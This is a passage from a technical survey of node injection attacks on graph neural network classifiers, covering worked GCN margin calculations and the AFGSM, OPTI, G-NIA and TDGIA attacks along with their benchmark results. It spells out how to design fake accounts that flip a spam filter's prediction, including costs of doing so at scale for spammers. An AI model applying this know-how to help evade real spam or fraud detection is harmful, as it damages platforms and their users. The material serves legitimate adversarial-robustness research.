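The attacker's position matters. Finkelshtein and colleagues picked the neighbour with the fewest links because they expected it to have more influence, which fits the GCN's normalisation. However, most of the gain over a random node may come from being a direct neighbour. The same choice helped at least as much against GraphSAGE on Cora, where accuracy fell from 70.7% to 57.5%, even though GraphSAGE in its usual form does not favour neighbours with few links.

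Tao and colleagues object that modifying an existing node requires a high level of access. This objection does not apply to the Twitter user, who edits his own account, but it does apply to the stronger version of the attack, in which the attacker picks the best-placed neighbour and may have to hijack it. An injected node can link directly to the target and has few other links, so it gets a similar position without hijacking.

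### A worked example with one GCN layer

Suppose a spam account $t$ has two contacts, $a$ and $b$, and the spam filter is a single-layer GCN. As in the Nettack example, each account's attributes give it a spam score and a genuine score. The spam score minus the genuine score is the account's own margin, which is +1 for $t$, $a$ and $b$. The attacker opens a new account $v$, with own margin $m$, and links it only to $t$.

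After the injection, $t$, $a$ and $b$ each have degree 4 and $v$ has degree 2, counting each account's link to itself. The GCN's normalisation turns these degrees into the weights below.

| Account | Own margin | GCN weight before | GCN weight after | Weight after, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | +1 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| $a$ | +1 | 0.289 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| $b$ | +1 | 0.289 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
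| $v$ | $m$ | – | 0.354 | 0.25 |

The margin of $t$ was 0.91 before the injection. Afterwards it is

$$3 \times 0.25 + \frac{m}{\sqrt{8}} = 0.75 + 0.354\,m$$

The target's margin falls below zero once $m$ is below about −2.12. A new account whose own margin is zero would lower the target's margin from 0.91 to 0.75, because the extra link dilutes the other contributions, but it could never flip the prediction.

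Wang, Cheng and colleagues also describe row-wise normalisation, a common alternative to the GCN's weights that takes a plain average. All four accounts then get a weight of 1/4, and $v$'s own margin must be below −3. The extra weight that a GCN gives to accounts with few links therefore reduces the size of the margin the attacker needs by almost a third.

A second layer brings in accounts two steps away. Suppose $a$ and $b$ each have two further contacts, all with own margin +1 and degree 4. Without the ReLU, the formula for $\hat{A}^2$ in the section on Nettack gives $v$ a weight of 0.265 and the existing accounts a combined weight of 0.8125, so the threshold is −3.06. In this example, the second layer makes the target harder to flip because the attacker has to outweigh seven accounts instead of three.

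### Why well-connected targets are harder

The one-layer calculation extends to a target node with any number of neighbours. If it had $k$ neighbours before the injection, each with degree $d$ (self-loop included), and every existing node has an own margin of +1, then the new node flips the GCN's prediction when

$$m < -\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{k+2}} + k\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}\right)$$

With plain averaging the condition is $m < -(k+1)$.

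| Target's neighbours before injection | GCN, neighbours of degree 4 | GCN, neighbours with the target's new degree | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.12 | −2.12 | −3 |
| 5 | −4.07 | −3.21 | −6 |
| 10 | −7.48 | −4.49 | −11 |
| 50 | −35.55 | −10.00 | −51 |

The threshold always grows with the number of neighbours, but in a GCN it also depends on how well connected those neighbours are. A target with 50 poorly connected neighbours is much harder to flip than one with 50 well-connected neighbours, because each well-connected neighbour has little weight. Neighbours of another class would make the attack easier, since they already lower the margin.

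Several experiments fit the pattern that injected nodes have more effect where nodes have fewer neighbours, though none tested a single-node evasion attack on a surrogate. *Cluster Attack* (2021), which used four fake nodes and an edge budget of ten, generally had less success against targets with many neighbours. The paper's conjectured explanation is that one fake neighbour makes less difference to such targets. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that poisoning by injected nodes was more effective when edges had been removed from the graph, which leaves nodes with fewer neighbours.

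How far the attacker can push $m$ is a separate question. In statistics, the breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can make a result arbitrarily wrong. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) puts it as low as $1/(|N|+1)$ for a node with $|N|$ neighbours, so one bad neighbour can be enough however many good ones there are. That result assumes the bad neighbour can take any value. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) makes the same point about a single corrupted neighbour but adds that the effect of adversarial edges is bounded.

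With bounded attributes, $m$ has a floor. If $c$ is the competing class, the new node's own margin is

$$m = \sum_i x_i\left(W_{iy_t} - W_{ic}\right)$$

For continuous attributes, the attacker can set every entry to whichever end of the allowed range lowers $m$. The Reddit data set of Tao and colleagues has 602 such entries per node. For discrete attributes, the attacker can switch on only $K$ words, and the best choice is those with the most negative values of $W_{iy_t} - W_{ic}$.

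According to Finkelshtein and colleagues, an average Citeseer paper contains about 0.9% of the 3,703 possible words, or roughly 33. If each of the attacker's 33 words lowered $m$ by 0.1, the new node would reach −3.3. That is enough to change the prediction for a target with two neighbours, even under plain averaging, but not for any of the targets with ten. A fake paper of normal length can have a much more extreme margin than a real one because the attacker chooses its words to sway the classifier. Raising the word limit helps less with each additional word, because the attacker uses the most effective words first.

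### AFGSM's shortcut

*Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2020) uses this near-linear relationship to calculate the new node almost directly. Its attack, AFGSM (approximate fast gradient sign method), uses Nettack's surrogate, $\hat{A}^2XW$. To keep the calculation simple, AFGSM treats the degrees of existing nodes as fixed, even the degree of the node that the new edge attaches to.

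When the new node has one edge, to the target node, their approximation of the target's scores simplifies to

$$S'_t \approx S_t + \frac{1}{2\tilde{d}_t}\,x_t W + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\tilde{d}_t}}\left(\frac{1}{\tilde{d}_t} + \frac{1}{2}\right) x W$$

$S_t$ is the row of scores before the attack, $x_t$ holds the target's attributes, and $\tilde{d}_t$ is its number of neighbours plus one. The middle term is the target's own information, which travels to the new node and back. The attacker's choice of $x$ affects only the last term, and the factor in front of $xW$ is always positive. He can therefore find the useful words from the surrogate's weights alone, without looking at the target's links:

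$$x_i^* = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } W_{ic} > W_{iy_t} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This would usually switch on far too many words. AFGSM instead samples from them at random, taking as many as an existing node has on average, and allows two words together only if they already occur together somewhere in the graph. Taking the strongest words first would lower the margin further than a random sample, and Tao and colleagues ran AFGSM that way when comparing it with their own attacks.

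If the attacker can add more edges, AFGSM holds the attributes fixed, calculates a gradient for every possible edge and picks the edges that lower the margin most. It adds further nodes one at a time. Its running time grows only linearly with the number of nodes in the graph, and Wang, Luo and colleagues ran the attack on a Reddit graph with almost 150,000 posts.

They justify fixing the degrees by arguing that one new node barely changes the degrees in a large graph. In a direct attack, however, the relevant number is the target's own degree. Ignoring the new link moves the threshold from −2.12 to −2.23 in the worked example, and from −1.52 to −1.71 for a target with a single neighbour. The approximation slightly underestimates the effect of a new node in these cases, most of all for the targets that are easiest to flip.

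Wang, Luo and colleagues mostly injected ten nodes with 20 edges and then retrained the victim model, so their experiments tested poisoning and provide little evidence about single nodes. On Citeseer, AFGSM lowered a GCN's accuracy on the target nodes from 89.2% to 22.4%, while ten nodes with random edges and randomly sampled attributes lowered it only to 77.2%. AFGSM was also much weaker when the attacker could choose the edges but had to copy the attributes of random existing nodes. Zügner and colleagues had found attribute changes less important, and Wang, Luo and colleagues explain the difference by the attacker's greater freedom with a new node.

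The Reddit test also shows that well-connected targets are harder to attack. The average post in that graph has about 70 links. Wang, Luo and colleagues gave the attacker half as many new nodes as the target had links, so about 35 for an average post, and twice that number of edges. The GCN still classified 57.2% of the targets correctly, down from 86.0% before the attack. Accuracy may have stayed this high partly because they did not let the attacker design the attributes on this data set.

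### OPTI and the Gumbel-Top-k technique

AFGSM works only for discrete attributes, and its formulas are specific to the GCN. Tao and colleagues wanted to find out how often one node can succeed when the attacker spares no effort, so they designed OPTI, which searches for the best attributes and edges by gradient descent. For each target node, it

1. adds a new node whose attributes and edges are free variables;
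2. runs the surrogate model on the changed graph;
3. calculates the target's margin and its gradients with respect to the attributes and edges;
4. changes both in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeats from step 2 until the result stops improving.

OPTI optimises attributes and edges together because each depends on the other. For example, a node linked to the target's neighbour may need different attributes from one linked to the target itself.

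The attacker can optimize continuous attributes with ordinary gradient descent. Edges and words are harder, because the attacker has to pick exactly $k$ candidates from a list. He could give each candidate $i$ a score $z_i$ and take the $k$ highest, but a small change in a score usually leaves the selection the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

OPTI gets around this with the Gumbel-Top-k technique. In its basic form, which *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) applies to sequences of words, one adds random noise to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and takes the $k$ largest results. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, this gives a random sample of $k$ different candidates drawn according to their probabilities. Tao and colleagues use a smooth version:

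$$p_i = \frac{\exp\left((z_i + \epsilon\, g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((z_j + \epsilon\, g_j)/\tau\right)}, \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $g_i$ is the resulting Gumbel noise, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the noise. The temperature $\tau$ determines how close the result is to a hard choice. Without noise, three candidate edges with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0 get weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the weights are about 0.99, 0.01 and 0, which is almost a hard choice but still has a gradient.

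The noise sometimes puts the second-best candidate ahead of the best one, so the search tries edges and words it would otherwise never test. Some of them may work better in combination. To pick more than one candidate, the technique repeats the calculation $k$ times, each time masking those it has already picked, and adds up the results. With an edge budget of one, $k$ is 1 for the edges, while for the words of a Citeseer paper $k$ is the limit $K$. After the optimisation, the attacker rounds everything to exact zeros and ones.

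### How far OPTI gets with one node and one edge

Tao and colleagues ran OPTI against a GCN on three data sets. In Reddit, the nodes are posts and the classes are communities; in ogbn-products, the nodes are Amazon products and the classes are product categories; and in Citeseer, the nodes are papers and the classes are research fields. The researchers targeted every node in turn, including those the GCN had been trained on, and allowed the attack to add one new node with one edge for each target.

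Under the OPTI attack, the GCN misclassified 100% of target nodes on Reddit, 98.60% on ogbn-products and 94.98% on Citeseer. It had already misclassified 8.15%, 21.01% and 22.04% of the test nodes without any attack, so OPTI did not cause all of these errors, but it must have changed the predictions for most of the nodes that the GCN had classified correctly.

The Citeseer figure depends heavily on the word limit. The 94.98% result came from allowing the fake paper as many words as the longest existing one. When Tao and colleagues lowered the limit to the average, the rate on the test nodes dropped to 86.97%. Citeseer is the only one of the three data sets with discrete attributes, and a floor on $m$ would produce this kind of drop.

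The attack probably also benefited from sparse graphs, which average only 3.7, 7.4 and 4.5 links per node. The Reddit graph is a small sample of the full data, and its average target has far fewer links for the injected node to outweigh than the average target in AFGSM's Reddit test (a later section covers how this sampling affects the results).

OPTI's success rates are a lower bound on how vulnerable the GCN is, although Tao and colleagues describe OPTI as a way to explore the upper bound of what a single node can do. Each success proves that a suitable node exists, but a failure may only mean that gradient descent did not find one. G-NIA, a trained attack generator that Tao and colleagues built to avoid OPTI's 1.17 seconds of optimisation per target, reached a success rate of 98.76% on ogbn-products, slightly higher than OPTI's.

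A bigger caveat for a black-box attacker is that Tao and colleagues measured these rates on the same GCN that OPTI used to design the nodes. The results therefore apply to a perfect surrogate. A different victim model has different weights $W$ and may combine neighbours differently, which changes both the new node's own margin and the threshold it has to cross. In the worked example, a new account with an own margin of −2.5 flips the target on a GCN surrogate but fails against a filter that takes a plain average. OPTI keeps lowering the margin after the surrogate's prediction has flipped, which should leave some room for such differences, but Tao and colleagues did not test its nodes on any other model.

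## Learning to attack target nodes not seen before

OPTI designs every new node from scratch, without reusing work from earlier targets. Tao and colleagues measured 1.17 seconds per target, which is fast enough for a spammer disguising one account. For someone selling this service to spammers, the time matters more, because a million accounts would take 13.5 days of computing, and a node designed a week earlier may no longer work if the target has since gained new contacts.

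There are too many possible nodes to try them all. Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* that a node with 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 has more than $10^{41}$ possible attribute rows.

But the solutions for different targets have a lot in common. In AFGSM's linear approximation, the words that best push a paper from one class towards another are the same for every target paper. An attacker who has solved the problem for a few thousand targets should be able to predict much of the solution for the next one. An attack generator is a neural network trained to do this. Given a description of a target node, it outputs an injected node in a single pass, with no new optimisation.

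### How G-NIA builds a node

G-NIA (Generalizable Node Injection Attack), the generator of Tao and colleagues, consists of two networks that run one after the other. The first produces the new node's attributes, and the second chooses its edge. In outline, the attribute network computes

$$x = \Pi\left(F_{\text{attr}}\left(r_t,\ w_{y_t},\ w_{b_t}\right)\right), \qquad b_t = \arg\max_{c \neq y_t} S_{tc}$$

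- $r_t$ is the target node's representation, a row of numbers that summarises the target and its surroundings.
- $y_t$ is the target's true class, and $b_t$ is the wrong class to which the surrogate gives the highest score.
- $w_{y_t}$ and $w_{b_t}$ are the columns of the surrogate's weights for those two classes. Each has one entry per attribute.
- $\Pi$ keeps the result within the rules. It squeezes continuous attributes into the allowed range, and it picks the permitted number of words when the attributes are discrete.

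The two weight columns show how much each attribute counts for each class. Suppose the spam filter's surrogate gives the word "free" a weight of 0.9 for spam and −0.3 for genuine. Adding that word to the new account's profile would raise the account's margin $m$ by 1.2, which is the opposite of what the spammer wants. If "thesis" has a weight of −0.2 for spam and 0.5 for genuine, adding it would lower $m$ by 0.7. The attribute network receives these weights as input, so it doesn't have to learn during training which words indicate which class.

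The target's representation $r_t$ is probably useful mainly because a real GCN has a ReLU between its layers. The values that the ReLU sets to zero depend on the target and its neighbours, so the same word can have a different effect on two targets of the same class. If the surrogate were exactly linear, the columns alone would be enough to choose the words.

The edge network then scores each node the new node could attach to, considering only the target node and its direct neighbours rather than the whole graph. The scores depend partly on the attributes the first network generated. Gumbel-Top-k uses them to choose one edge in a way that lets gradients flow through the choice. The example command that Tao and colleagues published with their code sets the temperature for this choice to 0.01, so the weights are close to 0 or 1 even during training.

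The edge sampler in GA2C, the generator from Ju and colleagues, can attach the new node to any node in the graph. It is made more likely to choose the target's direct neighbours, so that training converges faster.

### Training on some targets and attacking others

OPTI adjusts a node, while training G-NIA adjusts the weights of the two networks that produce the node. If $\phi$ stands for those weights and $V_{\text{tr}}$ for the training targets, the objective is to make the average margin small:

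$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{|V_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{t \in V_{\text{tr}}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(G'_t)_{t,y_t} - \max_{c \neq y_t} f_{\theta^*}(G'_t)_{t,c}\right)$$

$G'_t$ is the clean graph plus the node that the generator currently proposes for target $t$. Each target gets its own copy of the graph, so no copy contains more than one proposed node. The gradient flows from the margin back through the attacked GNN, whose parameters stay fixed, to the new node's attributes and edge, and then to $\phi$. All of this happens on the attacker's own computer, so he does not have to open thousands of accounts to train the generator.

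Tao and colleagues trained G-NIA on 80% of the nodes and tested it on the other 20%, with one new node and one edge per target. The table gives the share of test nodes that the GCN misclassified. Because the GCN had misclassified some of those nodes before the attack, the last column gives a lower bound on the share of correctly classified nodes that G-NIA flipped.

| Data set | No attack | AFGSM | G-NIA | Correct predictions flipped by G-NIA |
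|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 8.15% | 68.57% | 99.90% | at least 99.9% |
| ogbn-products | 21.01% | 85.76% | 98.76% | at least 98.4% |
| Citeseer | 22.04% | 84.60% | 85.55% | at least 81.5% |

The generator works on targets it was not trained on, and does nearly as well as a fresh optimisation. On Citeseer, it came within 1.5 percentage points of the 86.97% that OPTI reached on test nodes under the average word limit.

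G-NIA's advantage over AFGSM is large on Reddit and ogbn-products and almost nil on Citeseer. AFGSM was built for discrete attributes, which only Citeseer has among the three data sets, so the 31-point gap on Reddit reflects AFGSM's limits as much as G-NIA's strength. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* describes the two attacks as very close on discrete attributes and leaves G-NIA out of its comparison for that reason. When the attributes are words, AFGSM's simple formula seems to do nearly as well as G-NIA's trained network.

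All of these figures come from attacks on the same GCN that supplied the gradients for training, so they measure how well the generator works on new targets but not on a new victim model.

### What the speed-up is worth

Once trained, G-NIA needed 0.00253 seconds per target, about 460 times less than OPTI. At that rate, the million accounts from the earlier example take 42 minutes instead of 13.5 days. (Tao and colleagues took their timings on fairly small graphs, so both figures would probably be higher on a real social network.)

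The 0.00253 seconds does not include training, for which Tao and colleagues give no time. In the paper, they allow up to 2,000 passes over the training targets and stop early after 100 without improvement. The example command in their repository allows 10,000 passes and stops after 500 without improvement. If training took an hour, that would be as long as running OPTI on about 3,100 targets, so an attacker with fewer targets would finish sooner with OPTI. The generator is more useful to an attacker who targets thousands of accounts, or who wants an answer immediately when a new customer appears.

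A generator may also save queries when the attacker learns by querying the victim model. If the attacker optimises each node separately, every new target requires another round of queries, whereas a trained generator can reuse what it learned from earlier targets. Ju and colleagues train GA2C this way. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* does the same with G²-SNIA, and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* does so with TIRBA. All three use reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces a node, receives a reward based on how far the victim's prediction moved, and is updated to increase that reward. A later section covers how well this works.

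### Does a single edge need a network of its own?

Tao and colleagues attribute much of G-NIA's success to joint modelling, which means designing the attributes and the edge to suit each other. To measure how much it contributes, they ran an ablation, testing the model without it. The misclassification rate was only 62%, far below the complete model's rate on any of the three data sets.

That is a big drop, and it does show that this particular architecture needs the link between its two networks. It is weaker evidence that an attacker needs to choose the edge cleverly at all. In the two-layer worked example from the previous section, a new account linked to the target $t$ has a weight of 0.265 in the target's prediction. If the attacker links it to the target's contact $a$ instead, the weight is

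$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3 \times 2}} \times \frac{1}{5} \approx 0.08$$

The direct link is more than three times as strong. In a linear two-layer GCN, the direct link is stronger for every target, and it always gives the new node at least 1.5 times as much weight. A new edge also dilutes the contributions of existing neighbours, so weight isn't the only factor, and other GNNs distribute weight differently. Still, an attacker with one edge could reasonably attach it to the target every time and focus on the new node's attributes.

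Later generators connect the injected node directly to the target. G²-SNIA allows only this edge. TIRBA has an elaborate mechanism for exchanging information between attributes and edges, but the first edge always goes to the target, and the edge policy chooses only additional edges. TIRBA's main comparison allows a single edge, so the edge policy plays no role there.

Choosing edges is harder when one new node has to attack several targets, and Tao and colleagues also had G-NIA attack three target nodes at once. The GCN's normalisation makes this more difficult than three separate attacks. Suppose one new account is linked to three unconnected spam accounts, each in the position of $t$ in the one-layer example. The new account now has four links, including the one to itself, so its weight in each prediction falls from 0.354 to 0.25, and the own margin it needs goes from −2.12 to −3.

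The attributes also have to work for all three targets. If all three are spammers who want to look genuine, they need the same words. But if one is a genuine account that the attacker wants the filter to classify as spam, and there are only two classes, no single set of attributes can work for all three, because what helps with one target hurts with another. With more classes, the attacker may be able to push all the targets towards a class that none of them belongs to.

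### Where the attacker gets the target's class

G-NIA takes the target's true class $y_t$ as an input, both in training and when it attacks a new target. Tao and colleagues use the labels in the data set and do not explain how an attacker would obtain the label of a new target.

This is not much of an obstacle for the spammer, who knows that his account is spam. With only two classes, the most likely wrong class must be "genuine". An attacker who targets other people's accounts, or an online shop with dozens of product categories, would have to guess the class, use the surrogate's prediction, or query the victim model.

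The last two options give the attacker a predicted class, which changes the attack whenever the prediction is wrong. Suppose the GCN classifies a phone case as "books". Given the true class, G-NIA pushes the prediction away from "phone accessories", even though the prediction is already wrong. Given the predicted class, it pushes the prediction away from "books" and may move it into the correct category. On ogbn-products, the GCN misclassifies 21.01% of test nodes before any attack. If the attack corrected all of these and made all the other predictions wrong, it would change every prediction, but the misclassification rate would be only about 79%.

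Which input is better depends on the attacker's goal. If he only wants the prediction to change, the predicted class is the right one to use, and the true class is irrelevant. Ju and colleagues' reward compares the victim model's output after each new edge with its prediction on the clean graph, and adds a bonus if the prediction flips. TIRBA also starts from the victim's first prediction, then moves the new node's attributes towards the average of accessible nodes in the second most probable class. In G²-SNIA, the attacker gives the generator the class he wants the victim to predict, so he doesn't have to choose between the true and predicted classes. All three methods need access to the victim model's outputs, whereas G-NIA could use the surrogate's predictions. However, G-NIA's published success rates assume the true class and would probably be somewhat lower without it.

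### What "not seen before" means

The word "generalizable" in G-NIA's name refers to target nodes that were not among its training targets. These nodes are new to the generator only in that sense, because they were already in the same graph as the training targets during training, and the attacker can see the whole graph, including their attributes and links.

A held-out target is also likely to be close to training targets. If the split is random, each neighbour of a test node has an 80% chance of being a training target. For a test node with three neighbours, the chance that none of them is a training target is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Connected nodes tend to be alike, so the generator was usually trained on nodes that share the test node's class, much of its surroundings and many of its attributes. This makes the test easier than one with targets from an unfamiliar part of the network. It is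 still a fair test for an attacker who can see a whole fixed graph, since that attacker can train the generator on the neighbours of future targets.

The number of labels the attacker needs is the larger concern. G-NIA's loss uses the class of every training target, so with this split the attacker needs labels for 80% of the graph's nodes. Kipf and Welling's standard set-up for Cora labels about 5% of the papers, and the moderators of a social network will have checked a far smaller share of accounts. The attacker could use the surrogate's predictions in place of the missing labels, but this would introduce the errors just described.

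*Navigating the Black Box* (2025) sets a stricter standard for graph injection attacks in general. The attacker knows the true classes of only a small subset of the test nodes, trains a surrogate on them, and must attack a separate subset. The operator trained the victim model on other nodes, so the attacker and operator share no labels. G-NIA's results don't show how well a generator would do under these conditions.

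These results at least come from held-out targets, unlike those of some attacks that claim to generalise. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* trains G²-SNIA on targets drawn at random from the "target node set", and uses the same term for the 1,000 nodes on which it measures success. The generator can handle many targets and desired classes with one set of weights, which is useful, but success on its training nodes is not evidence that it works on new ones.

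A generator that passes G-NIA's test is still tied to the attribute format of its training data. Its attribute network outputs one number per attribute, so a generator trained on Reddit's 602 attributes cannot produce a Citeseer paper, which has 3,703 possible words. Within one social network, the format stays the same but the accounts change, and an account opened after the generator's training is a harder target than any of G-NIA's held-out targets.

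## New nodes and graphs that change over time

A social network gains accounts and links every day, but in most of the experiments described so far, only the attacker changed the graph. Papers on these attacks still report success on "unseen" nodes, a term that can mean three different things. Success in one sense is only weak evidence of success in the others.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

- **New to the victim model.** The operator trained the spam filter on Monday, and the target account opened on Tuesday. Its attributes and links played no part in training.
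- **New to the attack generator.** The target account has existed for years, and the operator may well have trained on it. The attacker merely left it out when he trained his generator.
- **New to the graph.** The attacker trains his generator, or writes a fake profile, on Monday and uses it against an account that opens on Wednesday. On Monday nobody knows what that account will post or whom it will follow.

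When an account joins the graph, the generator has not been trained on it, and neither has the victim model until the operator retrains that model.

The held-out targets of Tao and colleagues were new to G-NIA but not necessarily to the victim model. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) does test targets that are new to the victim model, because the defender has to train without the test nodes. Chen and colleagues adopted the same setting. The attacker still sees the complete graph before designing the attack, including the test nodes and their links, and lacks only the test nodes' labels.

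| Experiment | New to the victim model | New to the generator | New to the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, G-NIA | not shown | yes | no |
| KDD Cup 2020 contest (below) | no | no generator needed | no |
| Zheng and colleagues | yes | no generator needed | no |

### Why evasion tests mislead when the test nodes are known

In the transductive setting, the operator already has the target nodes and their links at training time. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that this makes a perfect defence against evasion trivial. The operator keeps a copy of the clean graph $G$, and whenever the model receives a changed graph $\hat{G}$, a preprocessing step swaps the copy back in:

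$$\tilde{f}_\theta(\hat{G}) = f_\theta(G)$$

The attacker's changes never reach a model that uses a stored copy of the clean graph, so an attack doesn't change its accuracy. Gosch and colleagues prove that this works for any GNN, and that if the GNN has the lowest possible error on the clean graph, no other model can do better under attack. Neither proof holds in the inductive setting, where the model has to classify nodes that are missing from the stored copy.

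Injection is even easier to block this way. A spam filter trained on Monday's graph could ignore every account that wasn't in it. This wouldn't lower accuracy on a benchmark where all the test nodes date from Monday, but on a real network the filter would leave every new account unlabelled and make no use of new links between old ones.

Nobody would deploy such a filter, but ordinary training can have a similar effect. Gosch and colleagues examined an earlier defence that used adversarial training, or training on graphs that an attack has just changed. Most of the defence's apparent benefit came from self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes of the clean graph and a second model trains on those labels as if they were true. The unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model learns what to predict for each test node before the attack begins.

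They then combined the two techniques in GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. Its accuracy on Cora barely changed even under severe attacks. The model could largely ignore the edges and reproduce the label it had learned for each row of attributes.

This problem mostly makes defences look better than they are. Training an ordinary GCN transductively does not make it immune to attack. *EvA* (2025) repeats the warning about memorisation, and in its own transductive test on the CoraML citation network, a gradient-based attack lowered a GCN's accuracy to 79.5% with the smallest budget and 56.9% with the largest. G-NIA's high success rates are also valid for the models it attacked, but they do not measure how vulnerable an operator would be if they made use of having seen the target nodes beforehand.

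Adversarial training can help even without this leak. When Gosch and colleagues kept the test nodes of Cora-ML out of training, GPRGNN lost about a quarter as much accuracy under attack with adversarial training as with standard training.

### The KDD Cup 2020 contest

KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, included a graph injection task in 2020. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. The graph was a citation network of 659,574 papers in 18 classes, and attackers targeted 50,000 test papers. They could add up to 500 papers with up to 100 links each. They had the graph and the training labels, but not the victim models or the targets' labels. Other participants submitted the victim models, whose parameters stayed fixed during the attacks.

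The contest was therefore a black-box evasion test, but a transductive one, which Zheng and colleagues call imperfect because a defender could memorise the genuine papers and pick out the injected ones. Defenders could also use a simpler clue, the number of links. Attackers wanted to use all the links the rules allowed, so many injected papers would have close to 100, and most submitted defences filtered out papers with about that many.

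At the limit, 500 fake papers with 100 links each provide 50,000 links, or one per target. This is much harder for the attacker than 50,000 separate single-node injections, because about 100 targets have to share each fake paper. In the one-layer example with two original contacts, an injected node with 88 links has a weight of 0.053 in the target's prediction, compared with 0.354 for a node with one link. Its own margin would have to be below about −14 instead of −2.12.

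The attacks worked far better on an ordinary GCN than on the best submitted defences. According to Zou and colleagues, most of the top attacks cut the ordinary GCN's accuracy from 68.37% to below 35%. Against the twelve best defences, they could hardly lower average accuracy by more than four percentage points. This average gives the most weight to the models that do best under attack. G-NIA's published tests used a GCN, a GAT and APPNP without added defences, so its success rates may also be lower against defended models.

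### TDGIA: edges first, then attributes

Zou and colleagues later designed a stronger attack for the same task, TDGIA (Topological Defective Graph Injection Attack). TDGIA makes the problem manageable on a graph of this size by choosing the edges before optimising the attributes, whereas OPTI optimises both together.

1. The attacker trains a surrogate GCN and uses its predictions as the targets' labels.
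2. He gives every target node $v$ a vulnerability score $\mu_v$.
3. He adds a batch of nodes, a fifth of the total, and links them to the targets with the highest scores.
4. Keeping those links fixed, he optimises the new nodes' attributes by gradient descent.
5. He recalculates the scores on the changed graph and returns to step 3 until he has used up the budget.

With the settings that Zou and colleagues chose, the score is

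$$\mu_v = (0.33\,p_v + 0.67)\,\lambda_v, \qquad \lambda_v = \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}} + \frac{0.1}{\deg(v)}$$

Here $\deg(v)$ is the target's number of links, $d$ is the largest number of links an injected node may have, and $p_v$ is the surrogate's probability for the label from step 1. The first part of $\lambda_v$ follows the GCN's weights and the second follows a plain average, so the attacker doesn't have to assume one type of victim model.

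Targets with few links score highest. With $d = 100$, $\lambda_v$ is 0.114 for a paper with two links and 0.015 for a paper with 50. The factor containing $p_v$ can lower the score by at most a third, so it matters mainly when two targets have similar numbers of links. In later batches, the factor also shifts the attack away from targets that the surrogate already misclassifies.

For the attributes, TDGIA minimises the average over the targets of

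$$\max(4 + \ln p_v,\ 0)^2$$

TDGIA's loss is zero once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-4}$, about 1.8%, after which that target no longer affects the attributes. If the loss were just $\ln p_v$, targets that were already fooled would dominate the optimisation, because the gradient grows without limit as $p_v$ approaches zero. TDGIA also passes each attribute through a sine function to keep it within the allowed range. Clipped values would have zero gradient and could get stuck at the limits.

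The table shows the weighted average accuracy of the victim models. For the contest graph, the victims are the twelve best submitted defences. For the other two data sets, Zou and colleagues trained seven types of GNN themselves. They injected 500 nodes in each case.

| Data set | No attack | AFGSM | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup 2020 | 68.57% | 64.74% | 60.49% |
| Reddit | 95.62% | 93.61% | 88.14% |
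| ogbn-arxiv | 71.34% | 66.96% | 58.53% |

On the contest graph, TDGIA lowered accuracy by 8.08 points, more than twice the 3.70 points of the best submitted attack. Most of the advantage came from how it chose edges, which almost doubled the loss of accuracy compared with spreading the links evenly over the targets, as most contestants had done. However, Zou and colleagues could study the submitted defences. They limited each injected node to 88 links so that it would pass the filters, which contestants may not have known to do.

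These figures are small next to G-NIA's. Unweighted average accuracy over the twelve defences fell by about 10.5 points, or roughly 5,300 of the 50,000 targets. The injected papers had up to 44,000 links between them, so the attack removed about one correct prediction for every eight links. With a single link per target, G-NIA made a GCN misclassify nearly every test node on Reddit and ogbn-products. The defences, the shared attributes and the lower weight of a node with 88 links all account for some of the difference. TDGIA is good evidence that injection works on large graphs against defended models, but it gives little indication of how often one node with one edge would succeed there.

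### Results on nodes that are new to the victim model

The Graph Robustness Benchmark keeps most of the contest's rules but requires inductive training. Zheng and colleagues assume that the operator trains on trusted data and then classifies new nodes, such as new users. They provide five data sets, ranging from 2,680 nodes to the 659,574 in the contest's data set, and use 60% of the nodes for training.

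They also sort the targets by number of links, remove the 5% with the fewest and the 5% with the most, divide the rest into three equal groups, and draw test nodes from each. The results below are averages over ten victim models, most with some defence, on the contest graph. In the random attack, the new nodes have random edges and attributes.

| Target group | Average number of links | No attack | Random attack | TDGIA | Loss to TDGIA |
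|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest links | 1.99 | 59.12% | 57.55% | 52.44% | 6.68 points |
| Middle | 5.12 | 67.15% | 66.69% | 65.28% | 1.87 points |
| Most links | 13.25 | 73.67% | 73.40% | 73.17% | 0.50 points |

This result, from evasion rather than poisoning, is some of the clearest evidence that well-connected targets are harder to attack by injection. Zügner and colleagues had found well-connected nodes only slightly harder to attack, but their method, Nettack, was allowed more changes when the target had more links.

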